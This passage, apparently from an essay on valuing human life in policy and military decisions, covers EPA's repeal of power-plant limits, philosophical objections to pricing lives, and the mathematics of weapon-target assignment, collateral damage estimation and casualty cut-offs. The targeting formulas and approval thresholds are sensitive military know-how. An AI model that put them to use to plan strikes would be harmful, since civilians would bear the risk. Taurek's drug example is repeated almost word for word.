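The direction is clearer in EPA's repeal of limits on carbon pollution from power plants in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Revokes Limits on Power Plants’ Climate Pollution* (2026) reports that EPA claimed savings of $370m for businesses but gave no figure for the cost to public health. The Biden administration had estimated that the limits would prevent 1,200 deaths in 2035. At $10m each, preventing those deaths would be worth about thirty times the savings. EPA now distrusts the methods behind that estimate,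 but the savings would be larger only if the true number of deaths prevented were below 37.

An EPA spokesperson told Carrier Management (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health. This is true in principle, but Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an opinion piece strongly critical of the agency, says that EPA has since extended the practice to other pollutants and no longer estimates the number of lives saved. If so, officials have neither a monetary value for deaths nor the count they need to treat deaths in any of the other ways.

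This only partly supports Viscusi. The administration already wanted to loosen environmental rules, so dropping the price may have been as much a result of that aim as a cause of the decisions. A study can also give deaths great weight without pricing them. Kent's study of nuclear defence put no price on a life, yet its main result was the number of survivors.

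## Moral costs that a single number leaves out

People can agree on how many deaths each option will cause, and even on a price for each death, and still think the model leaves something out. Philosophers have raised several such objections, which better forecasts would not remove. An analyst can meet some of them by adding a term or a constraint, but others concern things a model cannot represent.

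### Options that no scale can rank

Hirshleifer called lives and dollars incommensurable but still asked planners to compare them. Philosophers often use the word more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* defines two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

The best-known argument that such pairs exist comes from Joseph Raz, who compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equal, slightly improving the legal career would make it better than the musical one, and it does not seem to. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, named this the small improvement argument.

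The same thing can happen with the invented fleets. Fleet B costs $600m and loses 100 crew, while fleet C costs $900m and loses 40. Suppose a commander thinks hard about whether to spend the extra $300m to save 60 people and finds neither fleet better. The manufacturer then takes $1m off the price of fleet B. The cheaper fleet B is clearly better than the original, but the commander still does not find it better than fleet C. So B and C were not equal, because if they had been, any discount on B would have made it better than C.

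No objective function can reproduce this judgement. It gives each fleet a number, and if neither B nor C is better, their numbers must be equal. The discounted fleet must score higher than B, and therefore higher than C, but the commander denies that it is better than C. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* concludes more generally that numbers cannot represent even the order of incommensurable options. A model with a price per death will still pick a fleet, but only because the modeller entered a price that does not come from the commander's judgement.

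One reply is that one fleet is better but the commander does not know which. John Broome replies instead that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for others no fact settles it, not even the number of hairs they have. *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly objects that examples like Raz's cannot distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is vague.

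Vagueness explains the commander's judgement well. Suppose that saving a crew member is worth between $1m and $20m, and that no single figure in that range is the correct one. The choice changes from fleet B to fleet C at $5m, which is well inside the range. The discount raises that threshold only to about $5.02m, so it doesn't settle which fleet is better.

Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for real incommensurability. His argument relies on the principle that X is better than Y whenever it is false that Y is better but not false that X is better. Luke Elson's counterexample is a traveller who cares only about whether a country is large. Ireland is not large, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is the better destination and not false that France is, so by Broome's principle France is better. But France can be better only if it is large, so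 the principle would settle whether France is large, even though it is a borderline case. Broome has since accepted that the principle can fail, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases. Without it, vagueness is still a simple explanation of Raz's examples, but not the only possible one.

Chang proposes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Her argument uses a long series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each sculptor slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly worse than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and one small difference in creativity should not make a comparison impossible, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. The argument is weak where it moves from one small difference to many. Similar reasoning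 would show that a man who loses his hairs one at a time never goes bald, because losing a single hair never seems to make him bald.

These views all imply roughly the same practice for an analyst, which is to run the model at every reasonable price. Fleet A is worse than both B and C at any price from $1m to $20m per death, so the analyst can reject it and report the other two. The views differ about what the commander may do next. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. If B and C are on a par in this sense, the commander may choose either, but a model with a single price would present one of them as required.

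That freedom can cost money when there are several decisions. A commander who has ordered fleet B at a discount might switch to fleet C, then a year later switch back to fleet B at full price. Neither switch is a mistake by itself, but the air force ends up paying $1m more for the same aircraft and the same losses. A fixed price prevents this. So does a rule against taking any option worse than one already given up, which only requires remembering the earlier options.

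### The same number of deaths, shared differently

Suppose an air force has 100 crews and two plans. Under one plan, it sends one crew to certain death and keeps the other 99 safe. Under the other, every crew faces a 1 per cent risk of death. The expected loss is one crew in both cases, so a model that counts expected deaths gives the plans the same score. Many people would strongly prefer to share the risk.

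Stefánsson argues in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* that each additional bit of a person's survival chance matters less, morally, the higher that person's chance already is. On this view, raising one person's chance from zero to 10 per cent is worth more than raising another's from 90 per cent to certainty.

An analyst could put a preference for spreading risk into an objective function. Suppose the value of a survival chance s is √s. A plan that sends one of 100 crews to certain death then scores 99, because 99 crews have a chance of 1 and one has a chance of zero. A plan that shares the risk equally scores 100 × √0.99, or about 99.5. But the same function would rank a risk of 1.9 per cent for every crew above the certain death of one, although nearly two crews would then be expected to die. Anyone who wants to spread risk has to decide how many additional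 deaths to accept for it.

A story about American bomber crews in the Second World War, retold by Steven Pinker in *How the Mind Works* (1997), seems to show how strongly people feel about moral costs that a single number leaves out. At a base in the Pacific, a flier had a 25 per cent chance of surviving his quota of missions. Someone calculated that if planes left behind the fuel for the journey home, they could carry twice as many bombs and do the work in half the flights. If the fliers drew lots, half of them would fly to certain death and the other half would not fly at all, which would double each man's chance of survival to 50 per cent. In some versions the fliers refuse, but Pinker says only that nobody carried out the scheme.

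Pinker took the story from the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, whose *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) appears to be its earliest printed source. According to Pinker, Rapoport believed the story was true but could not verify it. Pinker's version gives no base, unit or date, and nobody seems to have found a wartime record, so it is safer to treat the story as a thought experiment.

The arithmetic is another reason for doubt. Let q be the chance of losing a crew on an ordinary flight, and suppose that a plane on a one-way flight carries m times as many bombs. A one-way flight always loses one crew. Ordinary flights that deliver the same bombs lose m × q crews on average. The scheme therefore saves lives only if:

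q > 1/m

If a one-way plane carries twice the bombs (m = 2), one-way flights save lives only when ordinary missions kill more than half their crews each time. But a flier with a 25 per cent chance of surviving 30 missions faces a risk of only about 4.5 per cent on each one. At that rate, one-way flights would kill about eleven times as many men as ordinary flights to deliver the same bombs. The story's figures favour one-way flights only if the quota was a single mission. A larger bomb load would strengthen the case for them, and on the first B-29 raid on Japan each plane carried thirty tons of fuel and only two tons of bombs. Yet even if a one-way plane could carry five times as many bombs, ordinary missions would have to lose more than a fifth of their crews each time before one-way flights saved lives, and few air forces could sustain such losses for long.

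The thought experiment is still useful if the quota is one mission. Out of 100 fliers, 50 die instead of 75, and every flier has a better chance of surviving before the draw. Until the draw, no one can complain that the scheme sacrifices him for the others. With the square-root function, ordinary missions score 50 and the lottery scores about 71 before the draw. Afterwards, half the men have a survival chance of 1 and half have none, so the lottery's score falls to 50, the same as for ordinary missions, even though 25 more men will live.

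So the answer depends on whether one judges the scheme before or after the draw. A commander has to give the order after it, when he knows which men he is sending. The fliers might also have had practical reasons to refuse. The winners would be relying on the losers to go, and a flier on an ordinary mission can at least hope that his skill will bring him home.

Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose in such arrangements have good enough reason to accept the result only if it could easily have gone the other way. An equal chance beforehand is not enough. The condition holds for a man who drew the short straw, but not for one whom the commander had already chosen, even if nobody on the base could have guessed the choice.

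### Whether the numbers count

The fliers' lottery is attractive because fewer men die. John Taurek denied that fewer deaths are in themselves a reason to prefer one option over another. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a drug that can save either one person who needs the whole supply or five others who each need a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin.

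John Taurek considered a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He argued that each of the six stands to lose one life, and that nobody suffers the combined loss of five. If the one person owned the drug, he would do nothing wrong by taking it himself, and Taurek thought a stranger was not obliged to rank the outcomes differently. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six an equal chance.

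The cost is that more people die on average. Some philosophers have proposed a compromise, a lottery weighted by the size of each group.

| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 1.7 |
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 1 |

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), defended saving the larger group without adding up losses. If one person needs rescue on each side, their claims balance. When a second person joins one side, a rescuer who still tosses a coin acts as if that second person were not there, and she can object on her own behalf. This is a good reply to the coin toss but is less effective against the weighted lottery, in which each additional person improves the group's chances.

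Walden, in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, questions whether tossing a coin makes the decision any fairer. Luck may already have decided who ended up in the larger group, and if so, that distribution is fair for the same reason a coin toss is. This reply may not hold in a military setting, because commanders decide who serves where. If an army fills its infantry with conscripts and its headquarters with volunteers, a rifleman did not get his position through a fair draw.

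Taurek's argument is also weaker against long-range planning than against a rescue. He accepted that people who jointly pay for a rescue service could agree in advance that it should save the larger number, because this improves everyone's chances while nobody knows who will need help. Similarly, when an air force chooses a fleet years ahead, future crew members do not know who will be shot down, so they all have reason to prefer the fleet that loses fewer of them, other things being equal. But this reasoning applies only to people who share the risk, so it does not justify protecting crews by moving the danger to someone else.

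### Acts ruled out whatever they gain

British ministers faced a choice of that kind in 1944, when Germany was bombarding London with V-weapons. The British could have used double agents to trick the Germans into aiming away from the centre. *Why moral theorizing needs real cases* describes the likely result as far fewer civilian casualties in central London and a smaller increase in parts of south London. The officials in charge of deception wanted to go ahead, but ministers in the War Cabinet opposed it.

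A model that minimised total deaths would have selected the deception. The paper argues that the ministers had a moral reason for their qualms. One possible reason is that people in south London had a right not to have their own government direct bombs towards them. But people in central London could reply that they were also entitled to protection, and that without the deception the government would be leaving more of them to die.

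Someone who thinks a right of this sort is absolute can write it into a model as a constraint. This is straightforward when the facts are certain, but Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) how hard it becomes under uncertainty.

In one thought experiment, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. Suppose that an absolute rule forbids killing an innocent person but allows killing someone who is trying to murder others, and that you cannot be sure whether the skier intends to kill. If any chance that he is innocent forbids shooting, the rule will forbid nearly all use of force, since complete certainty is almost never available. A defender of the rule therefore needs a threshold, such as allowing you to shoot if the chance of innocence is below 5 per cent.

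Now suppose that two skiers each threaten a different group of ten, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The rule allows you to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both, even though neither shot makes the other more likely to kill an innocent person.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person separately. Each skier has a right that depends on the evidence about him, and the pair has no further right of its own. In a model, this means writing one constraint for each person at risk instead of one for the whole plan. This removes the contradiction, but it also allows a commander to order 100 such shots, even though the expected number of innocent people killed is four and the chance of killing at least one is 98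 per cent.

The other main answer is to deny that the right is absolute. Many philosophers think it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but not to save a million. Suppose saving 200 others is the minimum that justifies killing one innocent person. A shot at someone whose chance of being innocent is p must then save at least 200 × p people. For a skier with a 4 per cent chance of innocence, that is eight people, so saving ten is enough. Two such shots must save 16 people and do save 20, so they are justified whether judged separately or together.

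This second kind of threshold gains consistency by turning the right into an exchange ratio of 200 lives to one. A modeller could include it in an objective function as a heavy penalty, but the penalty would apply only to deaths caused in the forbidden way, so the modeller would have to record how each person dies as well as how many die. There is also no obvious way to choose between 200 and, say, 2,000, and the choice could matter as much as the price of a life did for the fleets.

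### When the best option is still a wrong

Martha Nussbaum accepts that people must often choose between terrible options and that one may be clearly best. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), she distinguishes the obvious question of what to do from the tragic question of whether any of the options is free from serious moral wrong. Cost-benefit analysis can help answer the obvious question but not the tragic one, and it may hide the need to ask the tragic question at all.

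Suppose that a commander has promised to protect two villages but has enough troops for only one. The optimal plan is to defend the larger village, and everyone agrees that this is right. The commander has still broken a promise to the people of the smaller village, who may be owed an explanation, shelter and help with rebuilding. The optimum lists only what to do now and does not show whether the plan breaks a promise. If the commander runs the model again next month, the result will not take those obligations into account unless someone has entered them.

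One reply is that a commander who did the best thing possible did no wrong, since it is odd to blame people for failing to do what they could not do. On this view, the commander should feel regret but not guilt, as a driver might after an accident that was nobody's fault. But the villagers' claim to help does not depend on whether the commander deserves blame, just as a debtor who can pay only one of two creditors may be blameless and still owe the other money.

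A second reply is that an analyst can put the duties into the model, either as a cost of the option or as a constraint in the next plan. This works for shelter and rebuilding, which have costs, but less well for an apology or an inquiry, which would lose its point if the commander treated it as an expense to minimise.

Nussbaum thinks that the tragic question also has a practical use, because it directs attention to why the choice was so bad. She gives the example of poor families in India who depended on their children's labour and so had to choose between income and schooling. The state of Kerala arranged flexible school hours so that children could do both. Models can do more here than she suggests, because shadow prices can help an official see which limit, such as a budget or a shortage of troops, to remove first. But shadow prices cover only the limits that the modeller has written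 down. In a model that took the school timetable for granted, a family's choice between work and school would look unavoidable.

### What a price expresses

Elizabeth Anderson objects to putting any price on a person's life. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways, such as by using, admiring, loving or respecting them, and that an action is reasonable partly because it expresses the right kind of valuing. In her view, prices are suitable for things that people may use and exchange, so pricing a life treats it as one of those things, however high the price.

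Anderson also doubts that wages for dangerous work show what people think their lives are worth. A parent who takes such a job may see it as a duty to the family rather than as selling some of their safety. She wants citizens to decide questions of safety through public debate, where they can give reasons that willingness to pay does not reflect.

Defenders of the VSL reply that it is a price for small reductions in risk, not for a person. This answers part of the objection, but the distinction is hard to maintain once an analyst multiplies the figure by 1,000 expected deaths. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue more generally in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015) that what money expresses is largely a matter of convention, and that a society has reason to change a convention if keeping it does enough harm. By that reasoning, if refusing to price safety makes people less safe, a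 society has reason to stop treating the refusal as a sign of respect.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested how people react to trade-offs involving human life. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy who needed a $1m liver transplant. In one version, the administrator could instead spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. In the other version, the administrator could instead save a second child who also needed a transplant, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose and whether he found the decision easy or thought about it for a long time.

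Participants thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide in the tragic version, but worse of one who did so in the taboo version, even if he eventually saved Johnny. Participants who had read about a taboo trade-off were also more willing to support a campaign for organ donation, which Tetlock interprets as an attempt to restore their own moral standing.

These experiments show that many people share the reaction behind Anderson's view, but not that the reaction is right. The participants were judging a fictional administrator and did not have to run a hospital themselves. The results help explain why institutions avoid writing such analyses down. An officer who carefully weighs lives against money may look worse than one who never considers the trade-off, even if more people die under the second officer.

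The two versions also differ less than they seem to. A hospital's other needs include nurses, equipment and beds, and spending $1m on them would probably save someone. If the participants had read about that patient as well as Johnny, they would have faced a tragic choice between two lives. Money in a safety budget could usually save someone else too, but that person is seldom identified.

### What refusing to count can cost

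In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues converted published estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccines to limits on industrial chemicals, into the cost of saving one year of life. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10bn for each year of life saved.

The median cost of saving a year of life was $42,000, in 1993 dollars. It was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8m for controlling toxins. At the medians, the money that saved one year of life by controlling toxins could have saved nearly 150 through medicine. The underlying studies varied in quality, and the toxin estimates depended heavily on guesses about the effects of small doses, but no plausible error would eliminate a range that runs from net savings to $10bn per life-year.

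Tengs and John Graham (1996) then examined 185 measures for which they had enough information. Together, these cost about $21.4bn a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. They calculated that spending the same sum on the most cost-effective of these measures would have prevented about 60,200 more.

This estimate is an upper bound on what better planning could achieve, because much of the money was spent by companies obeying regulations, and no official could have transferred a factory's spending on filters to a hospital. Critics of regulation have often cited the figure as the number of people killed by wasteful environmental rules. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, pointed out that most of the environmental measures on the list had never taken effect, so they cannot have used up money that would have saved lives elsewhere. Most of the possible gain must therefore have come from measures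 such as cheap medical treatments that were reaching too few people.

Even a much smaller figure would be a serious problem for anyone who refuses to compare costs. The estimates for infantry and armoured units in the Second World War suggested similar waste. Like the comparison of two commands with different caps on deaths, the calculation requires no price on life, so Anderson's objection to pricing does not apply to it directly, and a society that wants to show respect for life has reason to look at the results. Anderson could still say that a life-year is too crude a measure, because people may reasonably care more about a danger that a company imposes on them than about one they accept.

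Incommensurability is a weaker objection here than it was for fleets B and C, since nobody has to compare lives with dollars. An official must still decide whether to count lives or years of life, because counting years favours programmes for the young. The estimates also have some bearing on Taurek's view. He allowed a policy of saving the larger number when it improves nearly everyone's chances, as a better allocation can before anyone knows who will fall ill.

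That condition fails if the people who lose protection can be identified in advance. Suppose a government stops enforcing a limit on a factory's poisonous waste and spends the money on treating heart disease nationwide. More people survive, but those who live near the factory face a higher risk so that others can face a lower one. They may have had a right not to be poisoned, and if some of them die, their families may have a claim against the government even if it chose the allocation that saved the most lives. The cost per life-year would be the same if the extra risk fell on everyone equally, or if no one had a right to be protected from it.

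## Civilian deaths in models for choosing targets

Like the factory's neighbours, people who live near a military target bear a risk so that others can gain. RAND's bomber study attached no cost to their deaths, and neither does the standard model for matching weapons to targets. Armed forces have mostly dealt with civilian deaths in a separate step, forecasting the harm from each attack and comparing the forecast with a limit.

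### Matching weapons to targets

The weapon-target assignment problem is to decide which weapons to fire at which targets. Let Vᵢ be the value of target i, pᵢⱼ the chance that one weapon of type j destroys it, and xᵢⱼ the number of such weapons fired at it. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chances of failure multiply. The problem is then:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every weapon type j

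The first sum is the total value of the targets expected to survive, and Dⱼ is the stock of weapons of type j. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) starts from the equivalent problem of maximising expected damage.

A second weapon fired at the same target achieves less than the first. If each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the first removes half of the target's expected value and the second only a quarter. Linear programming therefore does not fit the problem exactly, because it requires results to rise in proportion to the number of weapons used. Alan Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, showed that a linear version would ordinarily give a close approximation. Exact answers are much harder to find. There are about 10²⁶ ways to assign 20 different weapons to 20 targets, and *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the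 Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reports that no earlier exact method could solve a problem of that size.

The target values come from outside the model. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) studies one model that counts only the targets destroyed and another that gives each target its own value. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) simplifies its analysis by giving every target the same value. In a real campaign, officers would have to judge how much it matters to destroy a bridge or a radar, and they could not use the calculation to check that judgement.

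### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose target P is in a town and has a value of 10, while target Q is outside the town and has a value of 6. Weapon 1 has an 80 per cent chance of destroying P and a 70 per cent chance of destroying Q. Weapon 2 has a 50 per cent chance of destroying either. Weapon 1 is expected to kill 12 civilians if fired at P and one if fired at Q. Weapon 2 is expected to kill three if fired at P and none if fired at Q.

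| Assignment | Target value expected to survive | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 at P, weapon 2 at Q | 5.0 | 12 |
| Weapon 1 at Q, weapon 2 at P | 6.8 | 4 |
| Both at P | 7.0 | 15 |
| Both at Q | 10.9 | 1 |
| Weapon 2 at Q, weapon 1 unused | 13.0 | 0 |

The standard model selects the first row. If the planner adds a cap of five expected civilian deaths, the best assignment swaps the two weapons. This swap is expected to kill eight fewer civilians and leave an extra 1.8 units of target value intact. With a cap of three, the model assigns both weapons to Q and none to the target in the town.

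The planner could instead add a penalty for each death, measured in units of target value. Any penalty between 0.225 and about 1.4 selects the swap. But the choice then depends on the scale of the target values, which does not matter in the standard model or with a cap on deaths. At a penalty of 0.4, the swap scores 8.4 and the first row 9.8, so the model selects the swap, which has the lower score. If a staff officer then rates the same targets at 20 and 12 instead of 10 and 6, the first row scores 14.8 and the swap 15.2, so the model selects the first row, which would kill 12 civilians. Doubling the target values halves the weight of a civilian life relative to them, perhaps without the officer realising it.

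A model that treated civilian deaths as a second objective would show the commander every row except "both at P", which is worse than the swap on both objectives. The 2026 paper on critical infrastructure uses this method to look for the efficient frontier between damage and the cost of the weapons fired. The same mathematics would work for civilian deaths if the modeller replaced the cost of each weapon with the deaths it is expected to cause at each target.

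*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on assigning weapons with little communication between the systems that fire them, claims that advanced algorithms "minimize collateral damage" by allocating weapons better and more precisely. Better allocation can reduce civilian deaths, for instance by requiring fewer weapons. But in the example, the optimal solution to the standard problem kills 12 civilians, while swapping the weapons by mistake kills four. The paper's summary of earlier objectives lists target destruction, overall damage probability, the protection of defended assets and weapon cost, but not civilian harm. That omission is easier to defend when the targets are incoming missiles than when they are buildings in a town.

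### How armed forces forecast civilian harm

Whether a model caps civilian harm, penalises it or treats it as a second objective, it needs a forecast of that harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the five-level method American analysts used to produce one.

At the first level, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target. If it contains no civilians or protected buildings, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst repeats the check at the next level, with a more exact choice of weapon and tighter restrictions on the attack. Up to level three, the edge of the area is where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Level four assumes that civilians are indoors and considers damage to buildings instead.

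An estimate can therefore be "low" even when some harm is expected. If 50 people were standing just outside the hazard area, each with a risk of serious injury slightly below 10 per cent, nearly five might be seriously wounded, yet the analyst would not have to count any of the 50.

The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at level five. For each building or open area affected, the calculation is:

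casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is generally 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 otherwise. Suppose a strike affects 1,000 square feet of an apartment block, where six people are expected per 1,000 square feet at night. If the block is entirely in the outer half, the estimate is 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to two. If one corner is in the inner half, the estimate is six, so moving the aim point by a metre could triple the estimate.

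These figures include the injured. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) says the question at this level is how many people the attack will injure or kill. The estimate also depends on who counts as a civilian. In *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon told the journalist Charlie Savage that people who provide support services to an armed group are non-combatants if they neither belong to it nor take a direct part in the fighting.

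The 2015 method leaves out unpredictable passers-by and passing cars, weapons that malfunction, unknown delivery errors and secondary explosions. These omissions would tend to make the estimate too low. But a casualty factor of 1 assumes that everyone in the affected area is hurt, which may make the estimate too high. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the method is "not an exact science" and that nobody should present its result as a casualty count.

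One of these omissions, secondary explosions, mattered in Mosul in March 2017. An American aircraft bombed two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon's investigation found that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were there, and the investigating officer said the general would have refused if he had known. Adding secondary explosions to the formula would not have been enough to predict the deaths, because the assumed number of people in the building was also wrong.

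Regularly comparing forecasts with results could show how large such errors usually are. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon never checked expected deaths against actual ones. His own team had used old census figures. A Pentagon spokesman replied that so many factors affect civilian casualties that it is generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool. But Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said that such statistics were practical and that forecasts and outcomes did differ. Lewis has the better argument, at least about accuracy, because analysts can check whether attacks forecast to cause two casualties cause two on average without knowing how many people the tool saved.

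### The casualty cut-off

Under the 2015 method, the commander compares the casualty estimate with a cut-off in the rules of engagement. If the estimate is at or below the cut-off, the strike is classed as "low", sometimes with a condition. For example, if only the night-time estimate exceeds the cut-off, the commander may attack only by day. If the estimate is above the cut-off, the defence secretary or the president must approve the strike unless they have delegated that power.

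The American cut-off therefore determined who made the decision, and attacks above it could still go ahead. For a strike below it to be lawful, commanders still had to weigh the harm against the military advantage. The French military's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents collateral damage estimation as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that numerical limits grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001. A drone crew had found him, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were nearby. Gersten said that commanders wanted a number agreed in advance so that they could carry out such strikes without being overruled by lawyers.

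The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, although Gersten said that a target as important as Osama bin Laden would have had a limit of 30. A limit that rises with the target's importance is a rough exchange ratio between civilian harm and military advantage, though it can be set without any calculation.

Gersten also described calling General Lloyd Austin during the campaign against Islamic State to ask for permission to exceed the limit. He said Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". This may mean that the limit had little effect, or that officers asked only when they had a strong case. We cannot tell which from the number of approvals unless we also know how many strikes officers never proposed.

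The Pentagon dropped the cut-offs in 2018, saying that they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed, saying there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cut-off of zero was stricter than the law required and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His argument could justify a higher limit if the delay caused enough deaths, but it would require an estimate of those deaths. Neither man gave Defense Daily figures that would settle the matter.

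### One limit, many strikes

A cut-off limits the expected civilian casualties from each strike, but not the total across a campaign. If the cut-off is k and an air force carries out n strikes, the expected total can reach n × k even if every strike complies. With a cut-off of 20, that is up to 2,000 for 100 strikes and up to 20,000 for 1,000.

A lower cut-off does not guarantee fewer expected deaths in total either. Suppose one command has a cut-off of 20 and carries out 50 strikes with an average of 12 expected deaths, for a total of 600. Another has a cut-off of five and carries out 1,000 strikes with an average of two, for a total of 2,000. Woods could still be right that, for a given list of targets, reducing the cut-off saves lives. But the total depends as much on the length of the list as on the cut-off, and anything that produces targets faster can lengthen the list.

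The way a planner divides an operation into strikes can also affect whether it needs higher approval. Suppose the cut-off is 20 estimated civilian deaths. A single attack on two neighbouring buildings with an estimate of 30 would need higher approval. If the planner treats it as two attacks with estimates of 15 each, neither would need it, although the same people are at risk.

A cap on total deaths would avoid these problems and could save lives for the same military result. With a cut-off of ten deaths per strike, an air force may carry out 20 strikes that each kill nine people and destroy one unit of target value, but it must seek approval for a single strike that kills 12 and destroys 20 units. Under a total cap, a planner could see that the single strike achieves as much as the other 20 and kills 168 fewer people. But commanders might treat a total cap as an allowance to use up, and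 it permits a strike that kills many people as long as enough of the total remains. An armed force could use a total cap and a per-strike cut-off together.

### Whether "excessive" can be computed

The legal test is more demanding than a fixed limit on civilian deaths. The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the American manuals restate the rule in nearly the same words. Whether a strike breaks the rule depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so it may have been lawful even if it unexpectedly killed many people, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody.

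To compute whether harm is excessive, a model needs a measure of the harm, a measure of the advantage, and a rate for converting one into the other. The casualty estimate is a rough measure of the harm. Target values do not measure the advantage, because officers assign them to rank targets, and doubling them all does not change what the standard model chooses. A rating of 10 therefore does not indicate how many deaths a target is worth. The conversion rate is the same kind that Hirshleifer wanted for crews and dollars.

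A program might still be able to classify the clear cases. In the example of the two targets, weapon 1 destroys eight units of value on average at P and kills 12 civilians, or 1.5 deaths per unit. Weapon 2 causes 0.6 deaths per unit at P, and weapon 1 causes about 0.24 at Q. Suppose every reasonable commander would accept 0.3 deaths per unit and none would accept more than one. Then attacking P with weapon 1 is excessive and attacking Q with it is not, even though nobody has agreed on an exact rate. The program could classify these two attacks and refer the attack with weapon 2 to a person.

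The range of reasonable rates may be very wide, however. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm, and that commanders could disagree in close cases. It still expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases. Two writers with military experience concede in Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* that how people balance the two inevitably reflects their perspective.

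Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor", software that decides whether an autonomous weapon may carry out an attack. He and his colleagues described a prototype in 2009 and tested it in simulation. The software first blocks any proposed attack that breaks its list of legal rules or that the weapon's orders do not require. It then searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with little civilian harm. It permits the attack only if the remaining harm is acceptable for the target's level of military necessity.

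Arkin argued that such a machine might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because it would not act out of fear or anger and would not need to protect itself. The governor shows that the search can be automated, but it takes the level of military necessity as an input. Like the American cut-offs that varied with a target's importance, it therefore applies a judgement people have already made about how much harm a target justifies.

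The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, holds that people must make these judgements and remain responsible for them, but accepts that computers may help by providing information. One reason to leave the final judgement to a person is that military advantage can change quickly. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage while enemy troops are approaching it and very little an hour after they have crossed. A rating set in advance works only if someone updates it or has foreseen the change, and Arkin's approach needs a machine that can detect when its rating is out of date.

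The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol also states that civilian losses should never be extensive, whatever the military advantage. To follow this rule, a model would need a cap on civilian losses as well as an exchange ratio. Many military lawyers disagree with the ICRC, because the treaty prohibits "excessive" harm and does not mention extensive harm. If the ICRC is right, a model with only an exchange ratio would approve some unlawful attacks, however well its designers chose the ratio.

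### Numerical limits in Gaza

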